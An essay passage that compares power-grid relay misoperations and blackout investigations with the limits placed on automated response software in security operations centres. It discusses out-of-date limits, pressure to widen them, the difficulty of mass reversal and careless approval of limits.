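Grid companies track how often their relays operate incorrectly. In the western grid, 4.55% of protection-system operations in 2024 were incorrect, the lowest rate in five years, according to the *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) from WECC, which oversees reliability in that region. These errors include acting too slowly as well as disconnecting healthy equipment. ReliabilityFirst's *2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities* reports 133 errors in 1,843 operations (7.2%) for another region, where the rate was above 11% from 2016 to 2019.

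Human error caused 57% of the 214 western mistakes. Incorrect settings alone caused 88, up 60% in a year. WECC suggests that engineers may be unfamiliar with newer digital relays and that experienced staff have left. RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs* reports that wrong operations contributed to 34 of 60 transmission-related disturbances nationally in 2024. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation planned to focus on incorrect settings and relay failures in its first detailed report on the subject (NERC (2026)).

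So even a mature industry that can calculate its limits from physical laws and learn from thousands of operations gets a noticeable share of them wrong. It also has the records to find those mistakes and improve, which few SOCs have. Security is also harder because attackers can study a SOC's limits and work around them.

### When limits go out of date

A limit that was correct when someone set it can be wrong a year later. In 2003, the utility that owned the Sammis-Star power line assumed the line could carry 1,310 megavolt-amperes in an emergency, while neighbouring utilities used a figure of 1,076. The investigators couldn't determine when the utility had changed its figure or why it hadn't told the others.

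Limits set in advance can also work less well against a new danger than against the one they were designed for. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power after a rapid rise in voltage made generators disconnect one after another. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the automatic defence plans worked as designed, but had been built mainly to handle a shortage of generation. Some generators also disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed.

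The same event shows the weakness of relying on people instead. Spain had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but operators had to connect it by hand and did not have time to do so. The investigators recommended making that equipment automatic and checking the generators' settings.

North American grid companies have to recheck how their relays work together at least every six years, or monitor the current that a short circuit would produce and recheck when it changes by 15% or more (WECC). The second option is the better model for a SOC, because a server can take on a new role in an afternoon. A change to the server's entry in the asset list could suspend the software's authority to act on it until someone reviews the limits. This depends on staff keeping the list accurate, and it leaves the server less protected until the review.

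### Pressure to widen them

A tight limit inconveniences supervisors every time software has to wait for approval, but they don't see the outages it prevents, so limits tend to grow. Ten increases of only 10% each would raise a cap of 20 lockouts to 52.

Some proposals build this growth in. Mohsin and colleagues, who demonstrated their five-level scale in a simulated network, calculate how much autonomy software should have as follows:

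autonomy = 1 − (λ₁ × complexity + λ₂ × risk) × (1 − trust)

Every quantity runs from 0 to 1, and trust depends on the software's past performance, its uncertainty and how well it explains itself. If trust reaches 1, the last bracket is zero and the software gets full autonomy however risky the task is. With both weights at 0.5 and complexity and risk at their maximum, a trust score of 0.9 still gives an autonomy of 0.9, which falls in the highest level. Software could earn that score on thousands of harmless laptops and then use it on a server that controls a plant. Calculating trust separately for each kind of action would help, but a good record doesn't reduce the damage a mistake would do.

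Ghanem would record who approved each widening of the limits. Texas RE's *PRC-027-1 Compliance Internal Controls* gives grid companies similar advice about relay settings, recommending that they keep names, titles and signatures. Recording names discourages people from widening limits casually, but it gives no one a reason to narrow them. An automatic rule is more reliable for that purpose. Kang and colleagues would suspend the software's authority after repeated false positives on the same class of important system, so that the limits shrink unless someone acts.

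### Actions that are reversible only one at a time

Both proposals depend heavily on actions being reversible, but staff who can undo one action may not be able to undo a thousand. Equipment can often reconnect a single power line in under a second, but after the relays disconnected enough lines in 2003, parts of the United States waited four days for power. Reconnecting 3,000 laptops while nobody can log in also takes much longer than reconnecting one. Limits should therefore cap the total number of actions in a given period, as the lockout rule does.

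Undoing an action can also be dangerous. During the 2003 blackout, a line in Michigan reconnected automatically while the parts of the grid on either side of it were badly out of step. This can damage generators, though investigators found no sign of damage in this case. A server that rejoins a network after two hours of isolation can cause similar trouble if it sends old data to systems whose data has since changed. A rehearsal should therefore include the systems that depend on the isolated machine, and should last as long as a real isolation might.

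### Approving the limits without thought

The person who sets the limits can be as careless as an analyst who clicks "approve". Investigators of the Spanish blackout found that some large power stations seemed to still have the manufacturer's default settings for voltage support instead of the full range that the grid rules required. A security manager who accepts a vendor's recommended containment policy on installation day does much the same.

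A careless limit does more damage than a careless approval because the software applies it every time. But an organisation can take much more care over a limit. Approving 10,000 isolations a year at five minutes each would take about 830 hours. A team could spend a full working week on the limits in about 5% of that time. It could do work that nobody has time for during an intrusion: run the proposed policy against last year's alerts, count the isolations it would have caused, and ask the owners of the affected systems how each would have disrupted their work.

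The usual way to measure whether reviewers pay attention is to plant mistakes among the items they review. A SOC can do this with hundreds of alerts, but someone who approves four changes to the limits each year makes too few decisions for a meaningful score. Relay engineers use peer review, and WECC recommends strengthening it. For the most disruptive actions, a second person could work out the limits from the same facts without seeing the first person's answer. If one arrives at a cap of 20 accounts and the other at 500, at least one of them has made an assumption that they need to discuss before they let the software act.
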